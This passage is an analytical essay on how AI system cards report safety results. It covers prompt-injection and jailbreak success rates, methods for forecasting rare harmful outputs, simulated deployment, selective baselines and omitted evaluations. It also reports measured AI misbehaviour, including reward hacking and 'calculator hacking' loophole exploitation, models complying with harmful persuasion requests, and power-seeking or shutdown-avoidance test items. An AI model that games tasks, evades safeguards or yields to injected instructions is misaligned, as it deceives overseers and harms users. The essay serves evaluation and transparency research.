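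OpenAI published more failure rates in an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 system card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of its direct attacks on the largest model, Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These are rates per attempt in OpenAI's own test environments.

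Anthropic's reporting is the most detailed of the three, but readers can't compare its results across cards. The browser test allowed the attacker 100 attempts per environment in the Opus 4.5 card and ten in the Opus 4.6 card. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic announced that it would replace ART, on which its models had scored close to the best possible result for several releases. It chose the replacement for its more realistic and varied scenarios. The new test allows 15 attempts, compared with ART's 100. Comparisons within a card remain fair because Anthropic re-tests older Claude models on the new test, but the lower limit makes the final attack success rate smaller than it would be with 100 attempts.

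### Opus 5 and the value of two columns

The new benchmark grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). The competition was a collaboration between Gray Swan, several developers (including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic), the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Anthropic also tested. Sol's single-attempt rate is close to the 3.77% that OpenAI found with different attacks, so the 20% gives some idea of how high OpenAI's figure might rise with repeated attempts.

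For its adaptive tests, Anthropic now reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The last column below again uses the formula to show how many scenarios would have had at least one successful attempt if all were equally vulnerable. The figures are for Opus 5 with thinking and without added safeguards.

| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if equally vulnerable |
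|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (200 attempts per scenario) | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use (200 attempts per scenario) | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser use (10 attempts per scenario) | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

The computer-use row directly shows the concentration that the Opus 4.5 figures only suggested. The attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where its success rate was 7.5%. The per-attempt rates for coding and computer use are almost identical, but the weakness in coding was far more widespread.

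The two columns can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a safeguard that scans incoming material in the coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios broken rose from 8 to 11. The increase may be chance, but a card with only the first column would have shown a small improvement.

### Forecasting the worst request

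Adversarial tests deliberately provoke failures. Developers also need to know about failures that probably wouldn't appear in a test of a few thousand requests but would occur regularly when a model answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to predict such failures before any occur.

A model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses on one try might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Measuring it directly requires sampling many answers, so in most of their experiments they instead computed the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful sentence, which takes only a single pass through the model.

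Elicitation probabilities differ enormously between queries, and most of the risk comes from the few highest. The method therefore uses only the ten highest in the test. It converts each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the top scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit a line to the ten points, extend it to the rarity they care about, and convert the score back into a probability.

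Suppose, as an invented example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the queries become ten times rarer. A straight line in ψ means that it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%. A developer whose test produced no harmful answers would have good reason to expect some after release.

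From the same line, the researchers can estimate how many queries will exceed a given probability. They can also estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the formula from the start of the section with a different p for each query, and it avoids the assumption that failed for Opus 4.5.

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from separate samples of 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of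 the time, so some of its misses must have been very large. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. They used only substances for which none of an initial 100 queries had worked more than half the time. They then forecast whether any query in a larger set would, and were right 75% of the time. In another experiment, they varied the model's system prompt and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average.

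With a method like this, a card could report the forecast probability of failure on the worst of a million requests about nerve agents, along with the method's past errors, instead of just "no failures". But Jones and colleagues assumed that requests after release would come from the same distribution as the test requests, and they studied attackers who do not adapt. They also checked forecasts only for request sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set, far fewer than the billions of requests that motivate the method.

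The first assumption is a serious weakness. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) attributes the forecast's error to three sources: noise in the top ten scores, a tail that curves instead of following a line, and a test that happens to lack some rare and dangerous kind of request. The third makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in a hundred million is unusually likely to break the model, a test of a million prompts will probably include none of them, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred.

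Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, scoring each prompt by the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose training the model so that its worst scores do follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did. The evidence comes mainly from toy problems and small models, so it is too early to say whether this would work on a frontier model.

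### Measuring rare failures without waiting for them

Another group of methods estimates small probabilities without extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first showed how much a single answer can miss, using 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, on five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's default answer, produced by choosing the likeliest next word at each step, was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Which model is safer can also depend on the number of attempts, since Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more beyond about 1,000 samples.

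Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make it more likely to answer, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The correction makes the estimate right on average, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

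A developer could use this method to publish the probability of a harmful answer to each of its most dangerous test requests. It would have to include several wordings of each request, because Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rephrasing could change the probability by orders of magnitude. Outsiders usually can't run the method on a closed model, since it requires access to the model's internals.

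*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem with RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and responses. RareTrap generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, varies them and repeats the process. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 10,000. The researchers tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations.

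Eshra and colleagues have so far studied only wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long or repetitive answers. Their prompts come from random points in another model's internal representation of words and look little like what people type, so they warn against reading the probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Their method would suit a comparison between developers, in which an outside evaluator tests every model on the same prompt distribution and each developer reports the result in its system card.

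### Simulating a release

A developer can estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use by testing it on past conversations with users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. An AI grader then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind is used as the forecast for real use. After the release, OpenAI grades real traffic in the same way and compares the rates with the forecasts.

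The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Across releases, when the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, were right in 7 of the 13. OpenAI's system cards have printed the scores from those standard tests.

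The simulation did less well against a forecast that nothing would change. It was closer for only 11 of the 20 categories in GPT-5.4, and it was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better in the categories that changed substantially, where it was closer for 8 of 11. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting loopholes in a task that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behave differently when replayed. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

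The simulation can also miss rare failures, because the researchers set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occur in at least about 0.003% of traffic. This is the threshold the 3/n rule gives for a sample of 100,000. A behaviour just below it would still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies. That may be tolerable for mild rudeness, but it would be far too many for working instructions on nerve agents. The simulation therefore can't replace tests that deliberately look for severe failures, and Williams and colleagues don't propose that it should.

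The sample also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software built on OpenAI's models, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. These are some of the settings where a model is most likely to act on its own and to read material planted by an attacker. A low forecast rate for chat is therefore weak evidence that the rate for agents is low, although early experiments with simulated tools suggest that OpenAI could extend the method to agents.

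Within these limits, OpenAI could forecast in the card how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur per 100,000 replies, then add the measured rate a few weeks after release. Readers could then judge how far to trust the forecasts in the next card. Outsiders could try something similar, since Williams and colleagues found that replaying public WildChat conversations gave weaker but still informative predictions.

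## Comparisons chosen to flatter

Even when a model's failure rate is carefully measured, readers need a baseline to judge whether the model is safer than the one it replaces or than its rivals. The developer usually picks that baseline, and might choose an older model, a weaker rival, different test settings, a convenient set of questions or a different group of people. Any of these choices can reverse the conclusion without changing the new model's score.

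### The jailbreak test in the o1 card

OpenAI tested o1's resistance to jailbreaks in four ways. The hardest was StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark that combines forbidden requests with common attacks from the research literature. OpenAI reported a deliberately strict metric called goodness@0.1. Testers try each forbidden request with many different jailbreak techniques, grade the safety of every reply, and average the grades for the 10% of techniques that worked best on that request.

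Suppose a model fully refuses requests that use 27 of 30 jailbreak techniques and fully complies with those that use the other three. Its ordinary average would be 0.90, but its goodness@0.1 would be 0 because that metric counts only the three failures. The metric approximates an attacker who already knows which techniques work on a given request. A score of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that 28% of all jailbreak attempts succeed.

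These are the safety scores on all four tests, where 1 is perfect:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (goodness@0.1) | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Jailbreaks written by human testers | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Jailbreaks found in ChatGPT traffic | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Public jailbreaks added to the standard refusal test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

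In the main text, OpenAI wrote that the o1 family "significantly improves upon GPT-4o", especially on StrongREJECT, where GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1 scored 0.72. But o1's predecessor, o1-preview, had scored 0.84, so o1's shortfall from a perfect score was 75% larger (0.28 versus 0.16). OpenAI did not say how many requests it used, but by the standard-error formula used earlier for the refusal tables, the drop from o1-preview to o1 would be statistically significant with about 95 or more requests.

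A chart beside the sentence plots all four models, so an attentive reader could have seen that o1's performance had dropped. The exact figures are in the appendix, and OpenAI's commentary on the chart mentions only GPT-4o. Elsewhere OpenAI called the o1 models its "most robust models to date". That is true of the family, but on this test it is true only because the family includes o1-preview and o1-mini.

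Much of the o1 system card suggests that OpenAI did not pick GPT-4o to flatter o1, because GPT-4o was the usual baseline even where it made o1 look bad. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, attackers got harmful text out of o1 in 6% of attempts, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported this in the main text and explained that o1 gives longer and more detailed replies once an attack gets through. It also reported that o1 beat GPT-4o by 18 points on a test of virology troubleshooting, which makes o1 look more dangerous.

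OpenAI did mention o1-preview in the text when o1 had improved on it, though. In a test of social stereotypes, o1 answered 96% of ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 63% for o1-preview, and OpenAI pointed out the improvement. It also noted that o1-preview had done better in hacking exercises, but a lower score is reassuring in a dangerous-capability evaluation. A reader of the main text would therefore have learned that o1 had corrected one of its predecessor's faults, but not that it was less resistant to jailbreaks. Different teams writing their own sections could produce that pattern unintentionally.

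### Two predecessors for Gemini 4 Argon

o1 had a clear predecessor, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has two candidate baselines, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mowshowitz accuses Google of switching between them to keep Argon ahead. On thezvi, he says the clearest case is the results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and that there are several more.

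His account of Google's executive summary includes both baselines. Google compares Argon with 3.1 Pro on forbidden content, while on prompt injection it states that Argon "significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests". This confirms that the baseline changes, but it does not show that Argon would have lost to the other model in either case.

Google had no ideal earlier model to compare with Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) dates from February, when 3.1 Pro was the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the 3.8 Flash card to 2 September and the Argon card to 13 October, so Flash was much more recent, but it was also a lighter model. Google had planned a Gemini 3.5 Pro, which would have been the natural comparison, but according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, the company turned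 to Gemini 4 instead. Customers upgrading from 3.1 Pro and from 3.8 Flash would want different baselines, and a table with a column for each model would serve both.

Suppose Argon were as good as both older models, and their scores differed only by chance. Against one fixed baseline, it would win half the tests. If Google switched to the easier baseline for each test, Argon would win whenever it didn't score lowest of the three, which is two thirds of the time. Its chance of winning all of ten independent tests would still be only about 2%. Switching is therefore unlikely to produce a long run of wins by itself, but it can hide a few losses among real improvements. Mowshowitz seems to see Argon roughly this way, since he also calls it much stronger than 3.8 Flash in nearly every way and describes its resistance to prompt injection as world class.

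Requiring developers to always compare a model with its immediate predecessor would prevent this switching, but readers could still miss significant declines. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card reports safety results only as differences from Gemini 3.6 Flash, not as absolute rates. The automated measure of text safety got worse by 1.17 percentage points, and Google's summary is that the model "performs similarly". That is fair if 3.6 Flash broke the rules in 20% of cases, but if it did so in 1%, the rate has more than doubled. Small declines could also add up unnoticed. After five releases that each did 1.17 points worse than the last, the total decline would be nearly six points, even though every card could accurately have described its model as similar to the one before.

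### Rival models, test settings and question sets

Comparisons with other companies' models are harder to get right, because a developer knows less about them. In July 2024, the safety researcher Lawrence Chan examined several launches in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-4 in March 2023. On HumanEval, a coding test, Opus led by 84.9% to 67%. But OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where testers had tried both.

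Anthropic had added a footnote saying that Microsoft researchers reported higher scores for GPT-4, perhaps because of better prompts. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that they had used GPT-4 Turbo, with no special prompting. He thinks the resulting error was small, since in his own use Opus seemed slightly better than any GPT-4 model available at its launch. He also gives an innocent explanation for many such poor comparisons. Companies update their models with little notice and withdraw old versions, so even researchers at a rival laboratory may not know which version to test, or be able to get it.

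When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it compared the model with rivals tested under different settings. It reported 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, after letting GPT-4o reason step by step, while the rival models had answered directly. Under the same conditions as the rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's method in the caption but did not make clear that the other models had answered differently. Chan also noticed that OpenAI included only six of the ten standard benchmarks from Anthropic's launch post. He wonders whether GPT-4o did worse than Opus on the other four but offers no evidence.

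Majority voting can create a much larger gap. The metric cons@32 takes 32 answers from a model and scores only the most common one. If a model picks the right option on a four-option question 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time, a vote among 32 answers will be right roughly 80% of the time. (Voting lowers the score on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.) A chart that compares one model's vote with another's single answer could therefore show a wide gap between two equally able models.

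In the o1 card, OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o by 18 points on multiple-choice questions from its job interviews, scored by cons@32, and by 10 points on coding problems, scored on single attempts. OpenAI labelled both metrics but put the two leads in one sentence, so a reader who missed the labels might conclude that o1 had improved more at multiple choice than at coding, which the figures can't establish.

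A comparison can also flatter a model when the scores come from different sets of questions. Princeton HAL's *Provider*, a page of results for Google's models, lists scores on two versions of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on a cleaned-up version. Someone who mixed the two versions could make the small Gemini 2.5 Flash (59.0% on the cleaned-up tasks) look level with the much newer Gemini 3.0 Pro (58.8% on the original ones). Developers can reasonably repair or drop faulty questions, as long as they rescore every model in the table on the revised set.

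### Which humans?

For dangerous capabilities, a developer often wants to know how a model compares with people. The answer depends on which people it recruits, how long they have and whether they work alone. The o1 card has several human baselines:

| Test | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | Median expert 57%, expert consensus 80% | Every model beat the median and none beat the consensus |
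| Fixing faulty lab protocols, short answers | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 57% | Every model fell below both |
| BioLP-Bench, a published test of a similar kind | Average expert 38.4% | o1 scored 33–34% and o1-preview 36% |
| Long questions about biological threats | Strong answers by experts with internet access | Judges preferred o1 without safety training on accuracy 75% of the time |
| Changing a Reddit user's mind | Persuasive replies by other users | o1 and the other models ranked around the 80th to 90th percentile |

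On the first test, a developer could truthfully write either that its model outperforms the typical expert or that it falls short of expert performance. OpenAI rightly gave both results in one sentence. GPT-4o had already passed the median expert, so "better than the typical expert" would also have poorly described what was new in o1.

Experts who pool their answers do better than most of them would alone, for much the same reason that a model gains from voting. The fairest comparison therefore matches a single expert with a single answer from the model, or a panel with the model's majority vote. For judging danger, the choice depends on the threat. A model that matches one experienced virologist might greatly help someone planning an attack alone, who has no panel to consult. A comparison with the panel's consensus is relevant to the concern that the model could replace a whole team.

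OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk for biological threats because the model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, but it judged that people without expertise would still lack the hands-on skills. The rating did not depend on any single baseline. Testing the judgement about non-experts directly would require comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet, but the tests in the table compare models with experts.

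OpenAI's persuasion test used a demanding baseline: human replies that had been persuasive on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The models responded to posts from the same forum, and human raters scored the arguments. A percentile of 85 means that a random reply from the model had an 85% chance of beating a random human one. OpenAI said it would regard a result above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. Against ordinary replies, the same arguments would presumably have ranked higher and might have come closer to that mark, so the harder baseline made the model look safer in this case.

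Comparisons with people also depend on how much time the people had. METR found that an early version of o1, with suitable software around it, performed about as well on METR's tasks as people who had two hours for each. People given a week would probably have done better.

### Good reasons to change a baseline

Developers have to update their baselines over time, or their comparisons become useless. OpenAI compared o1's handling of images only with GPT-4o's because o1-preview and o1-mini could not accept images. In its persuasion tests, it switched to the latest version of GPT-4o because the model people were using had changed. It also replaced results from a near-final checkpoint of o1-preview with results from the released version. It warned that some figures would differ from those in the earlier card, and gave a similar warning about its hacking tests, whose method it had updated.

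In all these cases, the new baseline was closer to what users had, or the old one could not be run on the test, and the explanation did not depend on how o1 scored. Readers can reasonably ask for this kind of explanation whenever a baseline changes. When both baselines can be tested, the developer can also publish results for both in one release, so that readers can connect the two series. Anthropic came close to this when it re-tested older Claude models on its new prompt-injection benchmark. Some gaps are unavoidable, because retesting costs money and becomes impossible once a rival has withdrawn a model.

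### Tests that outsiders run on every model

An outside tester can give every developer's model the same requests, the same number of attempts and the same grader. Gray Swan, the security firm behind several of the attack tests in Anthropic's cards, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026 to bring such results together. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

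The last figure matters for the Argon report because 3.8 Flash is one of Google's two baselines. A model could cheat half the time on this test and still comfortably beat 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

Google's models resisted prompt injection best. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against its sibling Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model anyone can download. Engadget reports that another outside tester, Artificial Analysis, measured a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon and 54% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's favourable claims about Argon's resistance to injection and its lower hallucination rate therefore hold up against rivals that Google did not choose.

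Outside tests can also reveal differences between companies that comparing a model with its predecessor would miss. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures whether a model will try to talk someone into a harmful belief or act when asked. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. Among newer models, the rate was near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro went along with almost any request.

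Testing models under identical conditions can still be unfair to some of them. When METR first tested o1 with simple standard software for running it as an agent, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the software slightly, o1 did better than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had done with the standard version. An outside tester has to choose between using one setup for all models, which may suit some badly, and tailoring the setup to each, which brings back the tester's discretion.

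Comparisons can also mislead when they leave out safeguards outside the model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, which OpenAI (2025) describes as the first exercise of its kind. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them. Anthropic had switched off some of the protections that surround a model in real products. This makes it easier to compare the models themselves, but customers use the whole product, so a company with a weak model and strong filters would look worse in such a test than in practice. The results also became dated quickly, since OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published them.

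*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which proposes an outside test of 37 behaviours, argues that developers' own testing favours categories of harm that developers came up with over those that users might name. An outside test also reflects its designers' priorities, and the same paper warns that both human and AI judges can be biased. A common distortion is that a model can get an excellent risk score by refusing everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* addresses this by pairing each of its roughly 1,010 adversarial requests with a similar harmless one, so that such a model also gets a terrible score for needless refusals. However, Scale AI ranks models by the risk score and prints the refusal score in brackets, so the model would still come top of the list.

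Small samples also make the rankings less certain. A model that cheated in none of the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to about 12% of similar ones, by the rule of three. Chance could easily explain the gap between Astra's 0.8% and Fable's 4.1%, but not the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan also does business with the companies it ranks. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. It developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's models ranked near the bottom on both reward hacking and prompt injection, so that partnership shows no sign of favouritism. Developers can still quote the tracker selectively. OpenAI could lead its next announcement with reward hacking and Google with prompt injection, and both would be citing the same independent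 source correctly.

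## Evaluations that were left out

Readers of a flattering comparison can set the reported number against a better baseline, but when a result is missing, they first have to work out why. The developer may never have run the test, may have run it and kept the result private, or may have withheld the result because the details could help an attacker. The developer may also have tested a similar model and used that result for both, or someone may have published the result elsewhere. Unless the developer explains, these five cases look the same in a system card, though they deserve very different amounts of suspicion.

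### Publishing only the gains

Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on ten safety tests. The two models are equally safe, so each test is equally likely to show a gain or a loss. If the developer publishes only the gains, the card will show about five improvements and no regressions. A reader who assumes there were only five tests will calculate a 1 in 32 chance of getting five gains by luck, and will reasonably conclude that the new model is safer. Ten such tests produce at least three gains about 95% of the time, so the developer will almost always have several to publish.

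Selection also inflates the apparent improvement. If each difference has a standard error of 3 points and the noise follows a bell curve, the published gains will average about 2.4 points, although the average over all ten tests is zero. Even if the new model were 3 points worse on every test, there would be an 82% chance of at least one gain to publish. In dangerous-capability evaluations, the temptation is to leave out high scores, because low scores are reassuring.

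Evaluations can be left out selectively without anyone intending it. A team that gets a surprisingly bad result will probably look for a fault in the test, find one, and drop the test. A good result from an equally faulty test gets less scrutiny.

How much a missing result should worry readers depends on what they know about the testing. Suppose developers run a certain test on 60% of their models, get a bad result half the time, and publish only the good results. Then 40% of models have no published result because nobody ran the test, and 30% because the result was bad. A reader who sees no result should put the chance of a hidden bad one at 3 in 7, or 43%. The developer could resolve this uncertainty with one sentence in the card saying whether it ran the test. If it did, the chance rises to 100%. If it didn't, there is no hidden result, but the model's safety on that point remains unknown.

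### GPT-4.1 and Llama 4

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed at software developers, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to the excerpt published by AllSides (2025). Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had skipped its usual tests or had run them without publishing the results.

A month later OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT and opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with scores for several of its models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* gives GPT-4.1's scores as 0.99 on the standard refusal test, 0.86 on harder prompts, 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people and 0.23 on StrongREJECT. GPT-4o had scored 0.22 on StrongREJECT in the o1 card. If OpenAI measured both in the same way, GPT-4.1 was about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4o, which people were already using, so the missing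 card had not concealed a sharp decline on that test. The scores do not show whether OpenAI ran these tests before the release. OpenAI also said the hub shares only "a subset" of its safety results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

OpenAI's reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 is fair with regard to dangerous capabilities. If a developer has already tested more capable models and judged them safe to release, a weaker one is unlikely to give an attacker much extra help. But capability doesn't determine how well a model resists misuse. GPT-4.1 did worse on StrongREJECT than GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model.

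SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases on a financial-advice chatbot it had set up with 11 security rules. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI had reused the prompts from its GPT-4o tests, which may have put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage, and it has an interest in finding problems because it sells security testing. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 susceptible to misuse when they tested each other's models that summer, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

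OpenAI has since documented at least one of its less powerful models separately. In May 2026 it published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, with sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks, prompt injection and health.

Meta's Llama 4 is a clearer case of a developer not publishing its test results. Meta said it had tested the models for biological and cyber risks, but it did not share what it found. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta also released no technical report for Llama 4. Anyone can download the models, so outsiders can run their own tests, but they can't learn what Meta knew when it decided to release them. Amazon similarly reported a little adversarial testing of its Nova models without giving results.

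### Results published somewhere else

The American and British AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release and shared their findings with OpenAI. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) does not include those findings. Thirteen days after the release, a US government agency published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

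| Test | o1 | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (US, 40 tasks) | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 57% | 58% |

A writer could report a jump in hacking ability by quoting only the first row, or a decline by quoting only the second. NIST gives both and warns that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error. With 40 tasks, even the ten-point lead in the first row could be due to chance, although o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models solved.

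In tests by two government institutes, o1 performed about as well overall as models that were already available. These findings would have supported OpenAI's decision to release it, so their absence from the card is poor evidence of concealment. The institutes may have wanted to publish the results themselves. But anyone who read only the card missed those results, including the caution that the version tested had trouble using tools and might do better once that was fixed.

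A system card can also omit an earlier caveat. Anthropic uses LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, in its dangerous-capability evaluations. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that it considered the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous ability. It later reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored below the test's threshold, without mentioning that warning. The omission matters most for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the stronger safeguards it applied to Opus 4. Anthropic may have had a good reason to change its view, but only readers who knew the earlier card would have known to ask for it.

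### Results withheld for security

The British institute also tested o1's biological capabilities, but NIST reports only the American findings. NIST says the British institute "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time" and gives no reason. The institute may have feared misuse, since a detailed account of where a model helps with dangerous biology could guide someone who wanted that help, but the wording is equally consistent with an ordinary delay.

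OpenAI was more explicit about secrecy in the GPT-5 card, writing that it had added defences against prompt injection that it would not fully describe because attackers would try to get around them. It still reported three prompt-injection tests. Similarly, a developer can often publish the number of questions in a biology test, the score and a human baseline while keeping the questions secret. If even the score is sensitive, the developer can disclose that the test exists and name an outside body that has seen the result. The Seoul commitments' exception for risky disclosures rarely justifies silence about whether a test took place.

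### Testing one model in place of another

OpenAI sells a more expensive "Pro" version of its strongest reasoning models. GPT-5 Pro is GPT-5 Thinking with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, so the model works on the same problem several times at once before the system produces a final answer. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 card that it had not rerun its safety evaluations on Pro because the results for GPT-5 Thinking were "strong proxies." Firm examples of tests that a developer never ran are rare, because the developer usually has to disclose the omission, as OpenAI did here.

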